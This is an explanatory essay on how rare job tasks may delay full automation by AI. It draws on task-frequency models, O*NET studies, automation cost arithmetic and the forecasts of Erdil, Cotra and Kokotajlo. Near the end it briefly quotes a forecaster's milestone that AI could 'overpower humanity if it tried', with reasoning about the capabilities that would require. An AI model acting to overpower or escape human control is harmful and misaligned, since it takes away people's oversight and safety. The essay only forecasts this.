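# The long tail of rare job tasks and how long full automation by AI will take

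## What the argument says

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do much of office workers' daily work, and forecasters disagree about how long it will be before AI can do whole jobs without human help. Most jobs combine a few frequent tasks with a great many rare ones. According to one argument, the rare tasks will take far longer to automate than their small share of working time suggests, so a long time would pass between AI doing most of the work in a job and the job needing no person at all.

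An accounting clerk's job combines a few routine tasks with many rare ones. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes the clerks of forty years ago as recording transactions, reconciling statements and compiling financial reports. A clerk at a medium-sized manufacturer today does similar work, such as matching invoices to orders, entering payments, checking the books against the bank statement and chasing customers who pay late. Over a couple of years, the same clerk might also have to phone a supplier whose new bank details arrived in a suspicious email, recover a payment that went out twice, trace a credit note for a missing invoice, explain a five-year-old correction to an auditor, reconstruct a week of receipts after a flood, and deduct a court-ordered sum from a colleague's wages. These rare tasks are invented examples, and another clerk would have different ones.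 Each takes up almost none of the year, but the argument is about what hundreds of them add up to.

### Tasks and jobs

The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor defined a task in 2011 as "a unit of work activity that produces output", and later writing such as *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025) has kept that definition. A job is a bundle of tasks. The standard list of tasks in American jobs is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a task from an instance of it. Writing prose is a task, and writing the third chapter of a particular novel is one instance of that task. The long-tail argument is about how many kinds of task there are and how often instances of each occur.

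Automating a task therefore usually comes long before automating a job. Freund and Mann (2025) call the stage in between "job transformation", when the job title stays the same but the work changes. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI might find the data, run the analysis and draft the report in one go, but the company would still employ a data scientist to define the question, check the finished draft and present the report. Demirer and colleagues would call the data-finding and the analysis automated, since nobody inspects either before the next step begins, and the drafting "augmented", since a person verifies it.

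Some writers think it is wrong to treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, the software engineer Steve Newman points out that an engineer who finishes one piece of a large project also understands the rest slightly better, and that twenty such small gains may eventually lead to a new plan. People use skills like this throughout the working day, but no task list includes them, so they are easy to forget when estimating what AI still lacks. If Newman is right, a count of the remaining tasks understates how much is left to automate. The count is still useful because it makes the argument specific enough to check.

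A task is *automatable* when AI could do it well enough and cheaply enough, and *automated* when AI is actually doing it. The same distinction applies to *full automation*, which means that no part of a job needs a person, so a job could be fully automatable for years while people go on doing it. MIT Sloan reports that AI could do a minimally sufficient job, without edits, on roughly 50 to 75 per cent of text-based tasks, based on more than 60,000 evaluations by expert workers for MIT's FutureTech lab. This is a generous measure of what is automatable, because "minimally sufficient" work may fall short of what an employer would accept and the ratings cover quality but not cost. It also doesn't show how many employers have handed the tasks over to AI. *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026) is an interview in which Neil Thompson, the lab's director, explains why adoption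 keeps lagging behind what the technology can do and why the fixed costs of putting AI to work favour large firms.

### The long tail in numbers

The *long tail* is the many kinds of task that each come up rarely but together make up a real share of the work. The phrase comes from retailing, where it describes niche books and songs that each sell a few copies but together sell a great many. Kausik (2023) applied it to white-collar jobs in *Long Tails and the Impact of GPT on Labor* and called the common tasks the "head".

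In a simple model of such a tail, a job contains 1,000 kinds of task, and the k-th most common kind occurs in proportion to 1/k, so the second kind comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Each kind's share of all tasks is 1/k divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, which is about 7.49. The most common kind then makes up 13 per cent of all tasks. The rarest comes up about once in 7,500 tasks, or once in about 375 working days for someone who does 20 tasks a day.

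| Commonest kinds that AI handles | Share of the work | Kinds left over | Working days that bring at least one leftover task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 976 | practically all |
| 100 | 69% | 900 | practically all |
| 473 | 90% | 527 | 88% |
| 928 | 99% | 72 | 18% |

The last tenth of the work therefore contains more than half of the kinds of task. The right-hand column, which assumes that tasks arrive independently, is just as important to the argument. When nine tenths of the work is automated, the worker still meets an average of two leftover tasks a day, and only about one day in eight has none. Even at 99 per cent, a leftover task comes up about once a week on average.

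This distribution is only an illustration. The nearest thing to a measurement is in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, where Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used O\*NET's surveys of people in each occupation. Workers reported whether they did a given task and, if so, how often, on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Bouquet and Sheffi converted the answers into occurrences per year and computed each task's share of the total. The median occupation had 19 listed tasks and the mean was 29. On average, the top three tasks made up about 31 per cent of the total and the top five 46 per cent. Single tasks ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 27 per cent.

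So real jobs do have a core and a periphery, though work is spread more evenly across tasks than the 1/k rule predicts. If 19 tasks followed that rule, the top three would account for 52 per cent. But these data are of little use for measuring the deep tail. Bouquet and Sheffi warn that the O\*NET lists are "not a full census of workplace activities", and the entries are broad. For farm labour contractors, the single task "Pay wages of contracted farm laborers" covers the ordinary payday along with every disputed, misdirected or garnished payment. Most of the accounting clerk's dozen oddities would fall under entries this broad, so we can't tell from a list of 19 tasks whether they include several hundred varieties of work.

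Some rare tasks do appear on the lists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, working from the same surveys, estimate that a dental hygienist cleans deposits from teeth 6.01 times a day and runs a community health clinic 0.001 times a day, an average that includes hygienists who never run one. But running a clinic might take a whole day, much longer than cleaning one patient's teeth. Bouquet and Sheffi assumed that every task takes the same amount of time, and acknowledge that this may give too little weight to long, infrequent tasks. Rare tasks could therefore make up a larger share of hours worked than of task occurrences.

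Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the missing task durations. They had a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer, for every pair of tasks within an occupation, and then solved for durations that fit both this ranking and a seven-hour working day. They checked the rankings against those of ten or eleven workers in each of five occupations. The model's rankings matched the workers' about as well as individual workers' rankings matched their colleagues' consensus. The resulting hours are still estimates, but they show that a claim that AI can do "most of" a job means little unless it specifies whether it counts tasks or hours. Among massage therapists, 44 per cent of tasks are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could save a good deal of time on them, but those tasks fill only 16 per cent of working time. Among actuaries, 37 per cent of tasks are exposed, and they fill 89 per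 cent of working time.

### Four premises

The argument that a long tail of rare tasks will delay full automation needs four claims beyond the existence of the tail, and a critic can accept some of them while rejecting others.

*The remaining tasks are many and varied.* *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, says that a worker does a hundred things a day that require judgement and context picked up on the job. The claim requires the tasks to differ in the skills they use, which is harder to show than their number. Several of the clerk's rare tasks mostly involve finding out what happened and asking the right person about it. If most rare tasks use the same few general skills, then the count of 527 kinds is misleading and the tail is much shorter than it appears.

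*Each of them needs effort of its own.* Patel's example is a biologist's task of recognising macrophages, a type of immune cell, on microscope slides. Patel recounts that an AI researcher told the biologist that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a system for it would be easy. Patel argues that training one system for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task, would take more effort than it is worth, and that human workers are valuable because nobody has to do this for them. If every kind of task in the 1/k job took equal effort, the last tenth of the work would take more effort to automate than the first nine tenths together. The reward for each kind would also shrink, as the 500th makes up one five-hundredth as much of the work as the most common.

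Scale weakens this premise considerably. A task that one clerk sees every 375 days comes up more than 250 times a day among 100,000 clerks, and a software company that serves all of them has reason to deal with it. That helps only if the task is the same in every office, and Patel's example of the slides gives reason to doubt that it is. The premise fails altogether if an AI system that has learned the common tasks can do the rare ones without further work.

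*People stay in a job while AI leaves some of its tasks undone.* Kausik compares switchboard operators with accountants. Automatic dialling handled local calls first, then long-distance ones, then international ones, and once it handled them all, the operators were gone. Accounting software took over common tasks and left the unusual ones, and the number of accountants in the United States grew by about 35 per cent between 2000 and 2022, while the population grew by 18 per cent. Two cases are weak evidence, and demand for accounting may have risen for reasons unrelated to its rare tasks. The mechanism is still plausible where unusual tasks are mixed in with ordinary ones, as at a mortgage startup where most applications turned out to have something unusual about them.

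Rare tasks can keep an occupation from being fully automated, but most of its workers could still lose their jobs if a firm can combine the leftover tasks. Suppose ten accounting clerks each have two leftover tasks a day, and twenty such tasks are one clerk's workload. The firm could then cut nine of the ten clerks, even if the occupation is never fully automated.

*The milestone in the forecast requires all of the tasks.* The tail hardly matters for a forecast of when AI will do 90 per cent of the work, since 473 of the 1,000 kinds of task would be enough. It matters a great deal for a forecast of full automation, which surveys of AI researchers have defined in more than one way. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, three forecasters gave median estimates of how long it would take before 99 per cent of the remote jobs of that time could be automated. Because the 99 per cent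 refers to jobs rather than tasks, forecasters could ignore a few difficult jobs but not the difficult tasks within the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy said 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40. A later commenter on *AI Timelines* judged that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. All three estimates concern when AI could do the jobs and leave open when employers would actually automate them.

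### Three views

People who accept all four premises expect rare tasks to delay full automation until long after AI does most of the work. Others expect rare tasks to be automated soon after common ones, because they think whatever makes an AI system good at common tasks will carry over to the rest. A third group expects people to keep doing the last tasks, which will grow in value and become the most important part of the job.

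Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expressed a version of this last view in May 2026, when he said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, then "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans discusses this claim in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, using the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. The lawyer might spend the time saved on strategy and on understanding clients, and cheaper, better service might bring in more clients. Gans writes that there could also be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it.

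## The case that rare tasks will delay full automation

People who expect rare tasks to delay full automation point out that automating nearly all of a piece of work can bring very little of the benefit. For example, a car might drive itself on 99 trips out of 100 and need a person to prevent an accident on the other one. Nobody knows in advance which trip that will be, so a capable driver has to sit behind the wheel and pay attention on all of them. Cruise control and emergency braking are worth something, but most of the value of a self-driving car comes from freeing the hour or so a day that commuters spend driving. The 99 per cent car doesn't free that time, so it might be worth less than a tenth as much as a car that never needs a driver.

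Office work can have the same problem. At the mortgage startup where most applications had something unusual about them, the engineers expected to automate at least 90 per cent of the conditions that a loan has to meet, weighted by how often each comes up. They were right, but most applications still needed an employee. Some applicants had income from alimony or a second job, while others had a half-repaired roof or a former spouse on the title. Each of these oddities was uncommon, but together they prevented the company from offering instant approvals.

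Suppose an application has 20 items to check, and software handles each item without help 95 per cent of the time. If the items are independent, the chance that an application is processed without a person is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent. To process 90 per cent of applications without a person, the software has to handle 99.5 per cent of items without help, failing a tenth as often.

| Items that software handles alone | Applications that need no person |
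|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. At 95 per cent, the software fails on one item per application on average. If every application had exactly one such item, none would get through untouched, but if all the failures fell in the same few applications, 95 per cent of applications would. Real oddities probably cluster to some extent, so 36 per cent is likely too low. A recently divorced applicant, for example, may have both alimony and a former spouse on the title.

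The last few per cent matter this much only when a firm cannot work around the difficult cases. If a lender could spot odd applications on arrival, it could send them to a separate team and approve the rest automatically. Alternatively, one employee could monitor many applications and step in where necessary. Neither approach works well when a person has to react within seconds, as in the car, or has to understand the whole case to deal with any part of it. Mortgage conditions often depend on one another. For example, the lender may need one document only if another is missing, so an employee resolving the alimony question has to read most of the file.

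*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford, derives a similar pattern from the way people learn. In its model, doing one task makes a worker better at related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group therefore adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks that machines can't do. Automating the rest of the group adds more, because workers no longer need the practice. But if most of the gain comes with the last tasks, firms have a strong reason to automate them. The value of the last tasks explains why partial automation yields little, but it leads to a long delay only if rare tasks are also expensive to automate.

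### One person for many cases

A firm could employ one person to oversee many automated cases. Suppose 100 cars make back-to-back half-hour trips, and one trip in 100 needs ten minutes of remote help. The fleet would need help about twice an hour, for a total of 20 minutes, so one person could in principle oversee all 100 cars. That person would already be busy about a third of the time when a new call came in. The wait is tolerable if the car can pull over, but the arrangement doesn't work for a car that needs help within two seconds.

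The mortgage startup could have saved labour in the same way. Suppose an employee needs 30 minutes to read an application and three minutes for each of its 20 items, or 90 minutes in total. Once software handles 95 per cent of the items, the employee reads only the 64 per cent of applications that need attention and deals with an average of one item per application across all applications. The average time falls to about 22 minutes, a saving of three quarters, even though nearly two thirds of applicants still have to wait for a person. The startup lost most of the value because it wanted to offer an instant answer, but a lender that only wanted lower costs would have done well.

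The people who stay on to oversee the software may get worse at their work, because they rarely step in and so get little practice for the times when it matters.

### What a rare task costs to automate

A firm gains from automating a task if

set-up cost < occurrences per year × saving per occurrence × years of use.

Suppose a system to automate a task costs $20,000 to set up, saves $50 each time the task comes up, and lasts three years. The task has to come up about 134 times a year to be worth automating. If the set-up costs $200, twice a year is enough.

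The same rule applies to the 1/k job, with its 1,000 kinds of task. A clerk who does 20 tasks a day does about 5,000 a year. If that clerk costs the employer $60,000 a year, the average task costs $12, and the table assumes that automation saves the full $12 each time for three years.

| Set-up cost per kind of task | Clerks whose work the system covers | Kinds worth automating | Share of the work |
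|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1 | 1 | 13% |
| $20,000 | 10 | 12 | 41% |
| $20,000 | 100 | 120 | 72% |
| $200 | 1 | 120 | 72% |
| $200 | 10 | all 1,000 | 100% |

Spreading the set-up cost over a hundred times as many clerks has the same effect as cutting it to a hundredth. A large software supplier can spread the cost this way if the clerks' tasks are similar enough.

Considering each kind of task separately, as the table does, understates the savings from automating the whole job. A firm with one clerk might automate the 473 most common kinds of task, which make up 90 per cent of the work, and still have to pay the clerk a full salary. Automating the other 527 kinds would then save $180,000 over three years. At $20,000 each, they would cost $10.5 million to automate, far more than the firm would save. At $200 each, they would cost about $105,000, and the firm would go ahead.

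A bigger firm that has combined the leftover tasks of every ten clerks into one job has much less reason to automate them. It has already saved nine tenths of the wages, so automating the rest would save only $18,000 over three years for each clerk it started with. If automating each kind of task costs $20,000, the firm would need to have started with about 590 clerks to recover the cost.

Testing adds to the cost of automating a rare task. If a task comes up twice a year, a firm can test a system on it only six times in three years, and a system that fails 30 per cent of the time would still get all six right about 12 per cent of the time. AI systems have also needed many more examples than people do. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from Steve Newman's newsletter Second Thoughts, points out that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had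 logged millions of hours by August 2025 and were still progressing towards driving on motorways and in snow. Newman also noted that a model stopped learning once its developers released it, so it did every task as if in its first hour on the job. If each rare task needs its own examples, set-up costs will stay closer to $20,000 than to $200. A system that could learn from a page of instructions and a colleague's corrections, as a new clerk does, would reduce them to a few hundred dollars or less.

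### Skills that no task list shows

Even a firm that could automate every listed task cheaply might still need people for skills that aren't on the list. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Newman compares two of his own projects. In 2005 he and two friends spent about four months building the first version of Writely, later Google Docs. They fixed problems as they arose and could keep the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, which Newman founded in 2011, spent ten years and roughly 100 person-years of engineering on a system for searching the logs of complex web applications. There he had to review a month's faults to find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. After the company's largest customer left, he and his colleagues spent months choosing a new strategy and years carrying it out. Newman writes that he could not have done this in 2005.

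Choosing a new strategy after losing the largest customer is a rare task, but Newman's other examples are common. Engineers on a large project constantly have to pick out the details that matter, learn the system's peculiar faults and notice when a method has stopped working. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an analysis that likewise finds three parts of software work hard to automate: deciding what to build, verifying and answering for the result, and the deep understanding that both require. Willison finds AI helpful with the first two, but considers his own understanding the part that remains essential.

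Newman expects larger projects to need new skills. He disagrees with people who think that an AI able to run a one-month project will soon be able to run a project of any size by repeatedly applying the same planning and error-correcting skills. He thinks that full automation of software engineering requires AI that can lead projects of 100 person-years. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. This was about two hours when Newman wrote in autumn 2025, which he counts as about 16 doublings short of 100 person-years. If the length doubles every seven months, AI would reach 100 person-years around 2035, and he allows a few more years for it to become reliable. If it doubles every four months, his estimate is the early 2030s.

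The faster rate has held up so far. In July 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin reported, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that the length had doubled every four months since mid-2024 and that the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. At that rate, the remaining 13 or 14 doublings would take until late 2030 or early 2031. Reliability would take longer. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

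On these figures, full automation of software engineering would come at least four or five years after AI could do a day's work on its own. This assumes that the trend continues to task lengths that nobody has measured. Newman's case for the 100-person-year threshold rests mainly on one engineer's experience of two projects. The threshold also doesn't suit every job. A language model researcher commented on his essay that projects in that field usually last three or four months and are easier to divide up. An accounting clerk may never run a project that long.

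### Messy jobs

*Messy Jobs*, a book by the economists Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics and Jin Li and Yanhui Wu of the University of Hong Kong, makes a related argument about jobs in general. CAMO (2026), a research centre at the Hong Kong university, launched the book in June 2026. The economists think a job is protected from AI mainly by how hard its tasks are to separate, and little by its difficulty. Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, reports Garicano's favourite example, a bank manager who looks after small-business clients. AI can research a client's finances well, but the manager needs to know the results thoroughly to discuss them with the client, so the bank can't simply give the research to someone else.

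Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026) gives another example, the head of engineering at a factory. She decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them, and negotiates her plans with the workers and her superiors. Each decision affects the others, and much of the knowledge she needs is local and not found in textbooks.

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why the tasks in such jobs are hard to separate. Doing one task may make a worker better at another. When several people or machines produce one result, it may be impossible to tell whose mistake caused a failure, and clients want somebody they can hold responsible. The third reason, and the only one about rare tasks, is that customers' needs may be unpredictable, so a firm can't sort the work in advance into cases for AI and cases for people.

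Wu studied the problem at a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to recognise what customers weren't saying directly and to prevent the sort of conversation that ends up on social media. A senior manager told Wu that separating these tasks from the routine ones would take "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", and that coordinating them would cost too much. This is a good reason to doubt that one person can oversee many automated cases, at least where trouble starts in the middle of an ordinary conversation. But it is one manager's judgement about one system, and a better model would hand over to humans less often.

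A job can have a long tail of rare tasks without being messy. Garicano's example of a "clean" job is truck driving, because someone else loads the truck and plans the route, leaving the driver with close to a single task. Yet driving is also the standard example of work with countless rare situations, which have held back driverless cars for years. An accounting clerk's job has plenty of rare tasks too, but Garicano thinks firms can easily separate the clerical work from the rest. He cites US government projections that employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall by 6 per cent over a decade while employment of accountants and auditors grows by 5 per cent. Rare tasks seem to protect a job only when the firm can't split them off and give them to someone else.

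The economists' argument also depends on how hard it is to pass work between people and AI. In a talk on the book, summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano accepts that if coordination becomes easier, AI will take over more of the tasks and leave little of the original jobs. He describes an "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which AI can work alone and replace people, and says it is higher for messier jobs. This gives a reason to expect messy jobs to last longer than clean ones, but no estimate of how much longer. Wiblin concludes from several trials that AI was still much worse at messy tasks than at clean ones in mid-2026, though it was improving at both. No available test could show whether the gap was closing.

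### Erdil's twenty years

Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and about a 30 per cent chance that this happens within ten. He meant work that AI is actually doing, since he measured progress partly by AI revenue. The forecast often appears alongside arguments about rare tasks, but most of his reasons for it have little to do with such tasks.

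Erdil's main argument is based on revenue. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and he treated this as the revenue AI would generate by automating all of it. The chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent exponential rate. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has grown far more slowly since. Rare tasks could contribute to such a slowdown, but his argument does not depend on them.

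NVIDIA's revenue growth has not slowed so far. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, 103 per cent more than a year earlier. Erdil had noted that its annualised revenue was rising by about $20 billion every quarter, but over the past year the average quarterly rise was about $59 billion. At the current growth rate, annualised revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, slightly ahead of the exponential path that Erdil thought too optimistic. But spending on chips is an indirect measure of how much work AI does, and a year and a half of fast growth doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

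Erdil also expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He took the point at which all AI systems together match all human brains as a natural time for full automation. He estimated that one brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which would give eight billion people about 2,000 times the capacity of all NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. This argument doesn't depend on rare tasks either. Wiblin reports that the world's computing power for AI is tripling every year, which would close the gap around the end of 2031. He doubts that this growth rate can continue past 2030, because by then AI would be using a large share of all the chips that manufacturers can make.

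Rare and messy work matters more to Erdil's doubts about a sudden acceleration. Many forecasts that automation will come soon assume that AI will first automate AI research, which will then speed up everything else. Erdil thinks people overlook many details of a researcher's job when they think of it as writing code and interpreting experiments, so he expects it to be about as hard to automate as other remote work. This is close to Newman's argument. But Erdil also expects a shortage of computing power and real-world data to hold back automated researchers, even if they could do every task in the job. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that, within a decade, progress in AI algorithms would become ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in computing power.

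Erdil's remaining reason is *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that the things people find easiest are often the hardest for machines. Second Thoughts gives the usual explanation, that evolution has made people very good at skills such as seeing and moving but not at multiplying large numbers. Erdil infers that AI's advantage will shrink as it moves on to work that suits the human brain better. He writes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks with many steps, like online research. This supports the long-tail argument if rare tasks are mostly ones that people find natural, such as calming an angry supplier on the phone. But other rare tasks, such as reconstructing a week of lost receipts, might suit a computer very well.

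AI's cost advantage on software tasks has not shrunk, although Erdil expected it to. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3 per cent of the cost of a person, even as the tasks got longer. These tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, so the finding is weak evidence about tasks such as dealing with an angry supplier.

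Erdil had already shortened his forecast before 2025. In 2023 he gave a median of 40 years for a slightly different milestone. He doesn't appear to have published a new figure since April 2025. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks Erdil and more than a dozen other forecasters, and found that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Events since April 2025 have mainly weakened Erdil's expectations about revenue and computing costs, and have done much less to test his view that real jobs are messier than they look.

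## The case that rare tasks will fall soon after common ones

An accounting clerk who has never recovered a double payment can usually work out how to do it. The clerk looks up the payment, asks a colleague what the firm did last time and writes to the supplier. Nobody trained the clerk for this, and no employer prepares staff separately for each of the hundreds of unusual tasks that might come up. People who expect rare tasks to fall soon after common ones think AI will handle them the same way. They argue that once a system can learn unfamiliar work about as well as a person can, setting it up for a rare task takes little more than explaining the task, so it hardly matters how often the task comes up.

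Such a system could emerge if the general ability of AI models keeps growing until they can do unfamiliar work, or if AI speeds up the AI research needed to give models the abilities they still lack.

### General ability

A language model learns from text about almost every occupation before anyone prepares it for a particular job. Most of the clerk's rare tasks combine skills that common tasks also use, such as reading records and writing tactful letters. The model can learn whatever else it needs from a page of instructions or the firm's own files. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, because the model learns from the text in its input without further training. If it can also detect its mistakes and try again, these abilities may be enough for it to do a task it has never encountered.

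In the 1/k job, if AI takes over the most common kinds of task first, 527 of the 1,000 kinds remain when it handles 90 per cent of the work. Suppose instead that AI fails at tasks because they are difficult, and that rare tasks are no more difficult than common ones. Then AI that handles 90 per cent of the work would handle about 900 of the kinds, leaving about 100. The clerk would still meet two leftover tasks a day, but a single improvement in AI's general ability could let it handle many of the remaining kinds.

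The wait might then be short. If the hardest tasks in a job take a person eight times as long as the ordinary ones, and the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, AI would be able to do the hardest tasks one year after the ordinary ones. But a short task can also be hard, for instance because the records are missing or because the one person who knows the answer has left.

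People are the usual evidence that such general ability is possible. Evolution shaped the human brain for life on the savannah, yet the same brain can design rockets and run companies. In *AI Timelines*, the November 2023 dialogue, Ajeya Cotra said that language models had gone further beyond their training than sceptics had expected in 2020, but not nearly as far as people have gone beyond what evolution prepared them for. She thought developers could partly make up for this, because training already gives models a great deal of information about human work, and models could store lessons from each task and retrieve them later. Experiments are needed to determine how far skill at common tasks carries over to unfamiliar ones, but Cotra's forecast did not depend on it carrying over very far.

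### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies can train a model specifically for AI research. Such a model might be excellent at programming experiments but hopeless at calming an angry supplier. Cotra compared these early models to grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon. An early model would still help researchers develop a better one, which would do more of the research, and so on until a model could learn rare tasks in any job. Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo both thought this was the most plausible path. On their view, AI has to learn the rare tasks of only one occupation before it can help with all the others.

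The time saved depends on whether research keeps getting faster. Suppose the missing abilities would take 20 years to develop at the old pace of progress. If the pace is now double and stays there, they would take ten years. If it is now double and doubles again every year, they would take about three.

Oliver Habryka, who moderated the dialogue, doubted that extra engineers would help so much, since they could not speed up the supply of chips. Kokotajlo replied that about half of past progress had come from better algorithms. He thought his team at OpenAI could go about ten times faster if it had AI engineers who worked at ten times human speed. Cotra agreed there was plenty of room for better algorithms but said that "10x is a lot". She expected companies to spend some time rearranging their work around the first AI engineers before getting close to that speed-up.

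AI research may have a long tail too. Ege Erdil expected the AI of the early 2030s to lose track of long arguments, struggle to debug complex code that runs too slowly, and have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. Kokotajlo replied that these weaknesses would shrink within a few years, and that AI could speed up research a great deal even without good judgement about what to study.

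Amdahl's law supports Kokotajlo's second point. If AI did 90 per cent of the labour instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the labour would take a tenth of the time. At 99 per cent, it would take a hundredth. People could therefore keep doing the last 1 per cent of research for years without preventing a hundredfold speed-up in the labour. Making the AI faster would not increase that speed-up, because people would still take as long over their share. The calculation also leaves out the time that experiments spend running on computers, which extra labour cannot remove.

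### Three forecasts from 2023

For 99 per cent of remote jobs to be automatable, Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Kokotajlo thought AI would need far less computing power than Cotra thought it would, mainly because he expected developers to train it mostly on short tasks. He guessed that for every 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, a model would need at most 100 million examples of tasks lasting a million seconds, or about 12 days. He also expected AI companies to use AI engineers long before other firms did, and thought AI could by then do much of the tedious work of turning a capable model into a useful product.

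Cotra found this plausible and gave about a 25 per cent chance to Kokotajlo's median scenario or something faster. Her doubts were about in-context learning and how models behaved in strange situations. She said computer vision had seemed good enough for cars five or ten years earlier, except in the long tail of unusual situations, and it had taken bigger models and a lot of tinkering before self-driving cars started to be viable. She had also misjudged timing before, when products she had pictured for 2021 arrived only in 2023.

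Erdil gave a 50 per cent chance that models based on computing power captured most of what mattered. If they did, he would roughly have agreed with Cotra, but if not, he saw no other clear path to AI that could replace people and expected a much longer wait. His forecast was therefore very wide, with a one in three chance of more than 75 years and a one in five chance of more than 175. In his median scenario, engineers gradually fixed AI's odd weaknesses as it took over one task after another. That is close to the long-tail argument, but Erdil did not derive the 40 years from it. When Kokotajlo asked why the engineering should take 30 years after 2030 rather than 3 or 300, Erdil answered that he was giving the odds at which he would bet.

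They also disagreed about how to allow for unexpected delays. Erdil would multiply a forecast by some factor. Kokotajlo thought this was right for a plan that somebody has imagined step by step, but wrong for a trend that has held for years. He could imagine AI reaching the milestone in 2025, so he doubled the time and arrived at 2027, and he saw no reason to add another 15 years.

Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario to find out which events would change their minds. Each of them estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to a given stage. None had defined AGI precisely.

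| Latest stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model can use a screen, keyboard and mouse (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. It works in the background as a general assistant (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model plays some video games decently at the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Its range of reliable tasks keeps growing, and AI researchers are said to be twice as productive (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
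| 5. It does basically all the work of AI research at its company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's estimate jumps from 30 to 95 per cent at the fifth stage. He found it hard to imagine AI doing basically all the work of an AI company without being able to do nearly everything else. But if AI could automate the company's research and not its other tasks, he said, he might raise his 30 per cent only slightly, or not at all. Kokotajlo had only the research in mind. So they disagreed more about whether the remaining jobs would follow than about how soon AI would help researchers.

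Kokotajlo expected them to follow almost immediately. In a comment on the dialogue, he gave his best guess at the order of four milestones:

1. AI could do 99 per cent of the remote tasks of 2023.
2. AI could overpower humanity if it tried.
3. AI could do 99 per cent of all the tasks of 2023, including physical ones.
4. AI is actually doing 99 per cent of them.

The second would come before the third because an AI agent would need to be able to do original research to overpower people, but wouldn't need robots good enough for every manual job. He expected the first three in the same year, possibly the same month, and the fourth to take longer. On this forecast, the long tail of automatable work lasts only months, and most of the remaining delay comes from putting AI to use.

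### The bet and the revisions

Over dinner, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a test that might settle part of the argument. Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments but did not write code. He expected that within four years AI assistants would probably replace the engineers he needed, so that he could design experiments and interpret the results while AI did the programming and debugging. Erdil thought this would probably not happen within 15 years. They bet no money, but agreed that Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happened within four years, and that Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it did not.

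Three years after the dialogue, Kokotajlo is probably winning his bet. The AI engineering newsletter Latent Space had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and called it a fully capable AI engineer. The model helped choose and train other models, labelled data, monitored its own training runs, and found and fixed faults. Each agent cost about $6 an hour, and one main agent often managed 20 to 50 others. But the testers work in the field and could catch mistakes that a philosopher might miss, and OpenAI had given them generous free use. The bet also has a person choose the experiments, so a win would show that AI can replace an engineer, but not that it can replace a researcher.

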